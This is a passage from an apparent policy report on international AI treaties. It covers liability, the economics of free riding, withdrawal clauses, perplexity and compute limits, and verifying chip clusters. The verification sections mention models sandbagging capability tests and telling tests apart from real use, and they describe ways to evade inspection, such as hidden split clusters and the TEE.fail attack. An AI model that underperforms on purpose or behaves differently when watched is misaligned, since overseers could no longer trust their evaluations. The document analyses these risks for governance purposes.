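Cristian Trout applied this model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), arguing that frontier developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and be required to insure against them. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' safety practices and charge careless companies more. The SAFE AI draft would put part of this into American law by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

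Foreign victims would gain the most from a treaty. Australia wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI had been negligent, or that the US government had failed to supervise it. But the nuclear conventions generally send claims to courts in the country where the accident happened, usually the one with the plant. Negotiators would have to change that rule, because copying it literally could send Australian victims to a court in California.

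Liability caps also weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%, saving society an average of $1 billion a year. If the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, roughly the size of the American nuclear industry's compensation pool, the precaution would save the company and its insurers only $16 million, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it. Removing the cap would help only up to the point where the company went bankrupt.

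Nuclear liability also depends on knowing who operates the plant. An AI developer can be treated as the operator while it runs a model on its own computers. Once the developer releases the weights, a treaty would have to specify whether it is still liable for harm caused by copies that other people run.

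## How a treaty gains members and how they leave

A country that stays out of a treaty on frontier AI still benefits if the treaty makes a catastrophe less likely, but it bears none of the burdens. Economists call this free riding. To overcome it, a treaty has to give members something that outsiders can't get, or penalize countries that stay out. Governments also sign more readily if they know they can leave, but a limit that members can drop at short notice won't restrain them for long.

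### The economics of free riding

No court can make a state join a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty holds together only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simple version of his argument takes a group of identical states. Restraint costs each state *c* and gives every state in the group, itself included, a benefit of *b*. If *c* is greater than *b*, a state that acts alone loses. But *k* members acting together at least break even if

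*k* × *b* ≥ *c*

Suppose there are twenty states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5. Three members each get a benefit of 3 and give up 2.5, so each gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would no longer break even and would quit too, so nobody leaves. A fourth state already gets a benefit of 3 without giving up anything. If it joined, its benefit would rise to 4 but it would have to give up 2.5, leaving it with 1.5. It therefore stays out, and so do the other non-members, although each of the twenty states would gain 17.5 if they all joined.

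If the burden of restraint were 18.5 instead, nineteen states would join, but each would still gain only 0.5 from the treaty.

Frontier AI differs from this model in two ways. First, most states could join easily because a cap would require them to give up almost nothing. Second, a country that cuts its pollution helps a little whatever the others do, but one developer that ignores an AI cap could undo everyone else's restraint, so a hundred other members wouldn't make up for the absence of the United States or China.

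William Nordhaus's remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015) is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of fifteen regions, hardly any cooperation survived without the tariff, but a tariff of a few percent sustained a large club at moderate carbon prices. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs. By the same logic, mild penalties could sustain a treaty that only required incident reports, while a strict cap on training would need severe ones.

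### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to have overcome free riding. It could enter into force only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. It therefore covered most of that consumption when it took effect in January 1989.

Its rules on trade with outsiders are in UNEP's *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's online text of that clause:

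- **Chemicals:** Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, from non-parties from 1990. They had to ban exports to non-parties from 1993.
- **Products:** Members had to list products that contained these chemicals and then stop importing them from non-parties, unless they had objected to the list.
- **Technology:** Members had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and could not offer new subsidies, credits or guarantees for such exports.

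The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Members decided this was impractical because customs officers can't detect a solvent that has evaporated. The import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI would face the same difficulty.

Two details would be worth copying in an AI treaty. A non-party can keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has supplied the data to show it. A clause like this would suit Taiwan, which can't easily join a treaty as a state. A member that rejects a later set of controls counts as a non-party for the chemicals those controls cover. Under a similar rule, a state that joined an AI treaty to get chips would lose some of that access if it refused a later protocol on training.

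Poorer countries needed help as well as a threat. In the amended preamble of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties acknowledge that these countries require "additional financial resources" and access to technology. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet its limits, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India had held out for such help, and joined in 1991 and 1992. Richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

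Most countries have no frontier developers to convert, so an AI fund could instead finance testing institutes, defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and access to existing models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that a halt could work without worldwide membership if the coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Only members could then buy chips to run today's models.

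The protocol's limits also had to change as scientists learned more, and the parties adjusted them at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Because a majority vote can bind every party, a state that joins agrees to follow future limits even if it votes against them. This can deter governments from joining, but requiring separate majorities of developing and other countries made the rule easier to accept.

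Adjustments take at least a year, because proposals must reach governments six months before the meeting and another six months must pass after the vote.

It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed to the protocol's success, because the fund and cheaper substitutes arrived at about the same time. Negotiators still regard the rules as a model. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a paper on the planned plastics treaty, recommends that governments consider banning all imports of plastics from non-parties.

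### A coalition of middle powers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign against superintelligence, want middle powers to use trade in this way against the United States and China. They argue that a middle power can't win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. Its only other choice is to ally with one of the two and hope the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager".

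Their agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a state carries out dangerous AI research outside the agreed system of verification, the penalties rise in steps:

1. stricter export controls;
2. targeted sanctions;
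3. broad embargoes;
4. complete economic isolation.

The agreement sets out in advance which breach triggers which penalty, and all members act together. A government outside the agreement would know what to expect, and it couldn't easily single out one member for retaliation. The proposal also includes a right of armed self-defence for extreme cases.

The population threshold is harder to meet than the GDP threshold. On rough figures for 2025, the EU and India together would pass both, with about 21% of world GDP and 23% of world population. A coalition without India or China would need something like the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Unlike the Montreal threshold, which counted each state's share of the problem, the 20% thresholds count GDP and population, so this agreement could be in force even if no member state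 had a frontier developer.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take, but thinks no one could persuade the governments concerned to accept it. He argues that it offers them no way to back down and gives each a large reward for defecting. Washington could, for example, offer Japan cheaper chips and military guarantees to leave, and threaten Canada with tariffs if it stayed. Leicht also thinks that governments with strained budgets won't use up their influence on a global mission, and that open attempts from abroad to constrain American companies have hardened opposition to treaties in the United States.

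Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for members that defect. But they accept that the plan depends on middle-power governments believing that superintelligence could destroy them or leave them permanently under foreign control. Few governments have said anything close to that. The leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models promised only to explore a new institution, a much smaller commitment than embargoing the United States.

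A milder version looks more realistic. Middle powers could start with duties that few of them would mind, such as sharing incident reports, and give members better access to testing and security help. This would put little burden on members and give Washington less reason to retaliate, though it wouldn't force a superpower to stop training.

### When a holdout would join

A simple calculation shows why an agreement can be in force and still fail to attract the states that matter. Suppose that a coalition cuts off all trade with a holdout, and that the holdout cares only about the cost. It joins if

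*s* × *T* > *C*

where *s* is the coalition's share of its trade, *T* is what it would lose if all its trade stopped, and *C* is the cost of complying with the treaty. The coalition's share has to exceed *C* ÷ *T*, the tipping share.

Suppose *T* = 10 and *C* = 3, so the tipping share is 30%. All numbers in this example are invented unless the text gives a source.

| Coalition's share of the state's trade | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining | Result |
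|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2 | 3 | Stays out |
| **30%** | 3 | 3 | Indifferent |
| **40%** | 4 | 3 | Joins |

A coalition with 20% of the holdout's trade could be too small even if it imposed every penalty it had. But the middle-power agreement uses a coalition's share of world GDP, which can be quite different from its share of one country's trade. The EU and India accounted for about a fifth of American trade in goods in 2024. Adding Canada and Mexico would have raised that to about half, but they are also among the countries most exposed to American retaliation.

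New members can set off a chain reaction. Suppose the coalition accounts for 20% of every holdout's trade, each new member adds 15 percentage points, and three holdouts would join once the coalition's share reaches 15%, 30% and 45% respectively. The first joins and brings the share to 35%, which is enough for the second. The second brings it to 50%, and the third then joins. If the second holdout required 40% instead of 30%, the process would stop at 35%. Winning over one hesitant state early, with money or a longer deadline, might therefore matter more than winning over several that would have followed anyway.

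The calculation omits a good deal:

- **Retaliation:** A holdout can hit back, and members lose trade by imposing the penalties. The formula doesn't show whether they would carry on.
- **Substitution:** A state can replace some lost trade by buying elsewhere. It can't easily replace advanced chips, so the chokepoints in their supply chain could make a small coalition stronger than its share of trade suggests.
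- **The prize:** A state that stays out might win the race to superintelligence, or expect to.
- **The danger:** Racing could also end in a disaster that hits the racer.

The last two can be added to the formula. Let *p* be the chance that the holdout wins by racing, *W* the value of winning, *q* the extra chance of disaster that its racing causes, and *D* the damage to it from a disaster. It then joins if

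*s* × *T* + *q* × *D* > *C* + *p* × *W*

A 20% chance of winning a prize worth 50 raises the right-hand side from 3 to 13. If the holdout sees no danger, even a complete trade embargo, worth 10, isn't enough to make it join. But if it believes its racing adds a 15% chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, the left-hand side is at least 15, and the holdout joins without any trade pressure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes the 15% figure from surveys of experts. In its model, two states each choose between racing at that level of risk and pausing. Their choices depend above all on how much harm they think a loss of control would do, but also on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, and their uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Both pause out of self-interest if they expect enough harm, and both race if they expect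 little. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other state races to catch up.

This usefully corrects the idea that racing is always rational. But Roussel and colleagues see only limited room for a pause now, and their evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes partly from public polls and open letters. One co-author is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Fear of the other side also weakens the effect of danger in the formula. If Washington expects Beijing to race regardless, American restraint would remove little of the risk, so *q* would be close to zero. Changing what the two governments believe about the danger and about each other could therefore do more than any realistic trade penalty.

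### Three ways for the United States to join

If an American president did want to join, there would be three legal routes.

| Route | Approval needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty under the Constitution** | Two-thirds of the senators voting | New START, 2010 |
| **Congressional-executive agreement** | A majority in both houses of Congress | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), 1993 |
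| **Executive agreement** | None beyond the President's existing powers | Paris Agreement on climate change, 2016 |

The approval procedure can decide whether the United States joins an agreement. The Senate approved NAFTA in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, which was enough because Congress handled it as ordinary legislation. The UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities got the same vote in the Senate in 2012, but it failed because it was a treaty and needed 66 votes.

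Another advantage of a congressional-executive agreement for AI is that the same bill could approve the agreement and give a regulator the power to enforce it on American developers. This would avoid a gap like the eighteen months between ratification and legislation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Senate's rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so in practice the agreement may need 60 votes, compared with 67 for a treaty. Trade agreements have often avoided the 60-vote requirement because Congress agreed in advance to a quick vote, which it has not done for AI.

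An executive agreement is the fastest way for the United States to join a treaty, but also the weakest. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. An executive agreement also can't give a president powers over companies that Congress hasn't granted, so it would suit an incident channel but not, under present law, a cap on training. If Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI draft, which would allow limits on the pace of development, a president would have much stronger legal authority for an executive agreement.

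An old arms control statute narrows the choice further by barring the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments except through a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether a frontier model is an armament, but a president who signed a training cap on their own authority would invite that argument.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have to agree on a treaty's text before anyone can ratify it. Their slowest recent attempt in AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. States began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. More than twelve years later, they still haven't formally begun negotiating a binding treaty.

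Pressure to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons was strong in 2026. In September, more than 70 states signed statements saying they were ready to negotiate (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028.

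The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years to write an "instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

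Consensus can sometimes come faster. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, after about two years of work, but no army depended on them yet. Frontier AI is closer to the harder case, because the states that would have to accept limits already see the technology as vital.

Governments can also negotiate without the holdouts. When talks under the convention produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, which they signed fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was also negotiated quickly, but Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it. A treaty on frontier AI written this way could be ready in a year or two, but it would need trade terms or other benefits strong enough to bring in the two countries it was written to limit.

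### Withdrawal and notice

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving. Under Article 54, a party can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 rules it out unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state withdrawing under either exception must give twelve months' notice.

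Article 62 lets a party leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because people now discussing such agreements already foresee this. The International Court of Justice has also read the article strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's claim that political and economic upheaval had released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams.

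Most arms treaties therefore include their own exit clause. The table covers the main treaties in Finke's survey.

| Treaty | Notice | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | 3 months | North Korea, but other states dispute it |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | 3 months | No |
| **New START** | 3 months | No; Russia suspended it before it expired |
| **ABM Treaty** | 6 months | The United States |
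| **Nuclear weapons ban of 2017** | 12 months | No |
| **Paris Agreement** | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States, twice |
| **Montreal Protocol** | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | No |
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | 2 years, after an initial period | Japan, which ended it for everyone |

Arms treaties from the Cold War onwards generally let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, though in practice the state judges this for itself.

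Leaving a treaty can be messy, and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled North Korea's status. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, blaming American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that only one day of the notice period remained because the rest had already run in 1993. Many states rejected this claim, and the United States still considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. The legal dispute did little to hold North Korea back from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

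Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty. He considers a non-party that has been well behind but has just bought enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

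The length of the notice period depends on members having no reliable way to foresee or prevent such a build-up. With good monitoring of chips, they could accept a longer one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A member that leaves to race may be the more worrying case. The United States already has the data centres, so it could prepare a training run during the four-month notice period and start it the day the period ended. If China waited to see whether the United States was serious before giving its own notice, it would be bound by the limits for longer. Each might therefore give notice as soon as it suspected the other of planning to leave. Negotiators could reduce this pressure by letting every member suspend the limits on the day any major member's withdrawal takes effect.

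Another approach is to make leaving unattractive. Under Article XV of a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, a state that withdraws must first hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, so it would gain little by leaving. But it would be hard to force the United States or China to give up equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and either might refuse to sign because of this clause.

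Congress can also make it harder for an American president to leave a treaty. In 2023 it barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A law approving an AI agreement could include the same condition, though no court has ruled on whether such a condition is valid.

### Deciding when to relax a limit

A treaty might also end because it has achieved its purpose. None of the treaties in Finke's survey defines success. An AI treaty needs such a definition more than most, since a permanent cap would also give up whatever benefits better models could safely bring.

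Finke compares conditions under which members might raise a compute limit. The main tests are whether a condition reflects the real danger, whether members can tell when it has been met, and how much control it leaves to each government.

| Condition | Reflects the real danger? | Easy to tell when met? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed date** | Poorly | Yes | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
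| **No serious AI incidents** | Partly | Yes | Someone could stage incidents, and today's models reveal little about stronger ones |
| **A joint global AI project** | Partly | Yes | Governments would have to pool control on a scale with little precedent |
| **Progress in safety and preparedness** | Well | Partly | Experts don't agree on what would be enough |

Progress in preparedness is the best measure of danger, but nobody can yet define it well enough for a treaty. Finke therefore proposes bringing the cap into force first and leaving the definition for later. Members would create an organisation, which would have five years to draft the conditions. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

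This is more practical than asking negotiators to solve the problem at the start, but it gives a government that wants the cap to end a reason to reject every proposed condition and then oppose the extension. If negotiators made continuation the default, a government that wanted a permanent halt could block agreement to keep the cap in place. A vote like the Montreal Protocol's would at least stop a single middle power from deciding the matter.

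A fixed compute limit would also become less strict over five years. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer using the original limit after five years could do as much as one using 243 times that compute at the start. The members would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep it equally strict, long before they had to decide whether to relax it.

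## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors can count AI chips much more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. A limit on training compute is therefore the easiest kind to check, but as training methods improve, the same limit allows more capable models. Measures based more closely on what a model can do require inspectors to see more of a company's secrets. States can already find most very large data centres, but they have no proven way to confirm what a rival's chips are running, and they could miss a small hidden cluster altogether.

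### What a treaty could measure

| Measure | When inspectors could know it | What they would need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Before and during training | Chips, power use and running time | Better methods get more capability from the same compute |
| **Tested capabilities** | Mostly after training | The model itself | A model can do worse on a test than it could |
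| **Prediction of text** | During training | The model's predictions, and probably its training data and code | Leaves out skills that a model gains later in training |

Capability tests measure the danger most directly, since a treaty could forbid models that can help someone build a biological weapon. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and thieves could steal it in the meantime. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests to stay under a limit.

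Models might behave differently when tested, even if the developer hasn't instructed them to. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents explore 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that models hide what they can do.

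### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems and giving useful answers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

The model gives a probability *p* to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Over *n* tokens, its average loss is

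loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors. Under his plan, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

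OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI can surpass people. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes the next limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A treaty setting such limits would have to specify all three.

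Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

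Data on OpenAI's models support him on the first point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity cap set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

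In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress now, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The margin of error on the 52% runs from 35% to 75%.

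A perplexity cap would therefore roughly halve the pace, if the result carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. Ivanov isn't sure it does. The estimate also comes from a period when nobody had capped pretraining. Under a cap, companies would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

Gaming is a harder problem for a treaty than for a voluntary standard, because developers normally want a good score but under a cap would want a bad one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives that letter zero probability, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its perplexity, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also leave out some kinds of data or change how it splits text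 into tokens, perhaps for honest reasons. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Comparing developers looks more manageable. Companies split text into tokens differently and test on different material, so their published figures can't be compared directly. But Ivanov adjusted for the difference in tokens and got similar results on web text, computer code and other writing. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts. They support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider regime. However, they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that a company that left the agreement, or someone who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

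Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That would be a useful warning sign, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept as proof of compliance.

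### Why a fixed compute limit loses force

Pachocki's figures are also relevant to compute limits. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

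Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown in progress. Better methods are one likely reason it didn't happen. To the extent that they explain it, a developer training at a treaty's compute limit would have gotten a better model each year, and the yearly improvement would have grown.

But the figures don't separate better methods from larger runs, which a cap would have stopped. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had built up in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Two broader capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring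 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore poor evidence of how fast a compute limit would loosen.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of better methods directly by training small models with each year's public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

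After five years at that pace, a developer working at an unchanged limit could do what once took 24 times the compute. The limit would loosen much more slowly than at the pace Scher and colleagues cite, but still enough to defeat its purpose. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and used models that were tiny by frontier standards, so progress at the frontier may well be faster. Their result also suggests that a treaty restricting research on algorithms would miss the larger source of progress unless it covered data as well.

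Compute is still the best trigger for inspection, because a government can estimate it before a training run starts and without seeing the model, but it works less well as the only limit. Negotiators could use compute to decide which runs need a licence, require capability tests during and after those runs, and lower the compute threshold on a fixed schedule.

### How small a cluster states would have to declare

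Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. It reaches 10²⁴ operations, where the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins, after

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

If states had to declare only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a cheater could train a prohibited model in a month on a cluster that did not have to be declared. The right threshold depends on the limit on training and on how long a hidden cluster could run before someone found it.

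| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| **80** | 1 year | 99 years |
| **1,000** | 29 days | 8 years |
| **8,000** | 4 days | 1 year |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 29 days |

If inspectors could count on finding a hidden cluster within a year, a training limit of 10²⁴ operations would require states to declare every cluster of about 80 chips or more. Eighty chips fill ten ordinary AI servers, which fit in one room. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, states would only have to declare clusters of about 8,000 chips or more. A cluster of that size draws around 11 megawatts and needs a building that is hard to hide. A stricter limit on training therefore requires much more intrusive inspection.

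If the rule covered only clusters of 80 or more chips, a developer could split the work among smaller ones. Ten hidden clusters of 79 chips could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 37 days, if communicating over long distances didn't slow them down. States would therefore have to add up all the chips each owner controls. If training became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would also have to fall to about 27 chips after one year to give the same protection. The rule should count computing power instead of chips, because each newer chip does more work.

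### Counting chips and finding data centres

Checks would begin at the packaging plant, where inspectors could record each new advanced chip's serial number before it left, then follow the chip to a registered owner. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and their memory. The companies already keep most of these records, but a treaty would have to give inspectors access to them, including at Huawei and its suppliers in China.

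Even if inspectors tracked 99% of a million chips, they would leave a large gap, because the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Chips bought before the treaty are even harder to trace, especially those smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues propose searching for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use and short-notice inspections. They warn that the search gets harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

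Satellites can find the largest data centers because the cooling equipment, substations and years-long construction work are visible from above. They can't distinguish a room of ten AI servers from any other server room.

Chips could also report their location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to a server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. This would help an honest owner prove that its chips had not moved. A smuggler would not install the software or would keep the chips offline, so a treaty would have to treat any chip that does not reply as missing.

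### Confirming what a declared cluster is running

Inspectors can find a data centre without knowing whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this with six largely independent layers of checks: one built into the chips, two using separate devices attached to them, and three relying on people, such as whistleblowers. The table gives a version of such a system.

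| Layer | What is ready | What needs development | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Recent Nvidia chips can confirm which software they have loaded | Protection against an owner who tampers with the hardware | Older chips and undeclared ones |
| **Devices that record network traffic** | Data centres already log much of their traffic | Tamper-proof recorders and a secure way to check samples | Work inside a single server |
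| **Sensors for power and other physical signals** | Meters are cheap and common | A reliable way to tell training from other work | Training that imitates ordinary use |
| **Whistleblowers** | Legal protection in some places, including California and the EU | Safe channels across borders, and asylum | Small projects with loyal or closely watched staff |
| **Interviews with staff** | Weapons inspectors have long experience | A right to question engineers in private | Well-rehearsed lies |
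| **Intelligence gathering** | Satellites, intercepted messages and informants | Ways to share evidence without exposing its source | Small sites that use little power |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or put through hostile tests. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances. The two positions are compatible, because an agreement that covers only the largest data centres needs much less new technology than one that requires checking every chip.

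The security features in today's chips are too weak to rely on against a hostile state. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD secure processors and used those keys to undermine Nvidia's system for proving what its chips are running. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a government cheating in its own data centre would have.

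Recorders on the network would allow a more direct check. The developer declares its training run, and the device stores encrypted samples of what the chips sent each other. Inspectors later pick some samples at random and repeat that part of the computation on a computer both sides trust. If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false, checking *n* samples exposes it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

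If 5% of the work is false, checking 60 samples gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching it. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would need an agreed margin of error, and a cheat would try to keep false results within that margin.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pretraining. The model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers, and the chips need less constant communication with each other. Power readings might not distinguish the two activities. A perplexity cap meant to slow pretraining would therefore push developers towards the kind of training that inspectors find hardest to recognise.

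Several weak layers can together make a strong system. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. An undeclared cluster has no monitoring devices, so only the three human layers would apply, and the chance would fall to 66%. Baker and colleagues wrote about AI work that uses thousands of chips, so their system suits a limit near 10²⁶ operations much better than one at 10²⁴.

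### Inspectors on site and people inside

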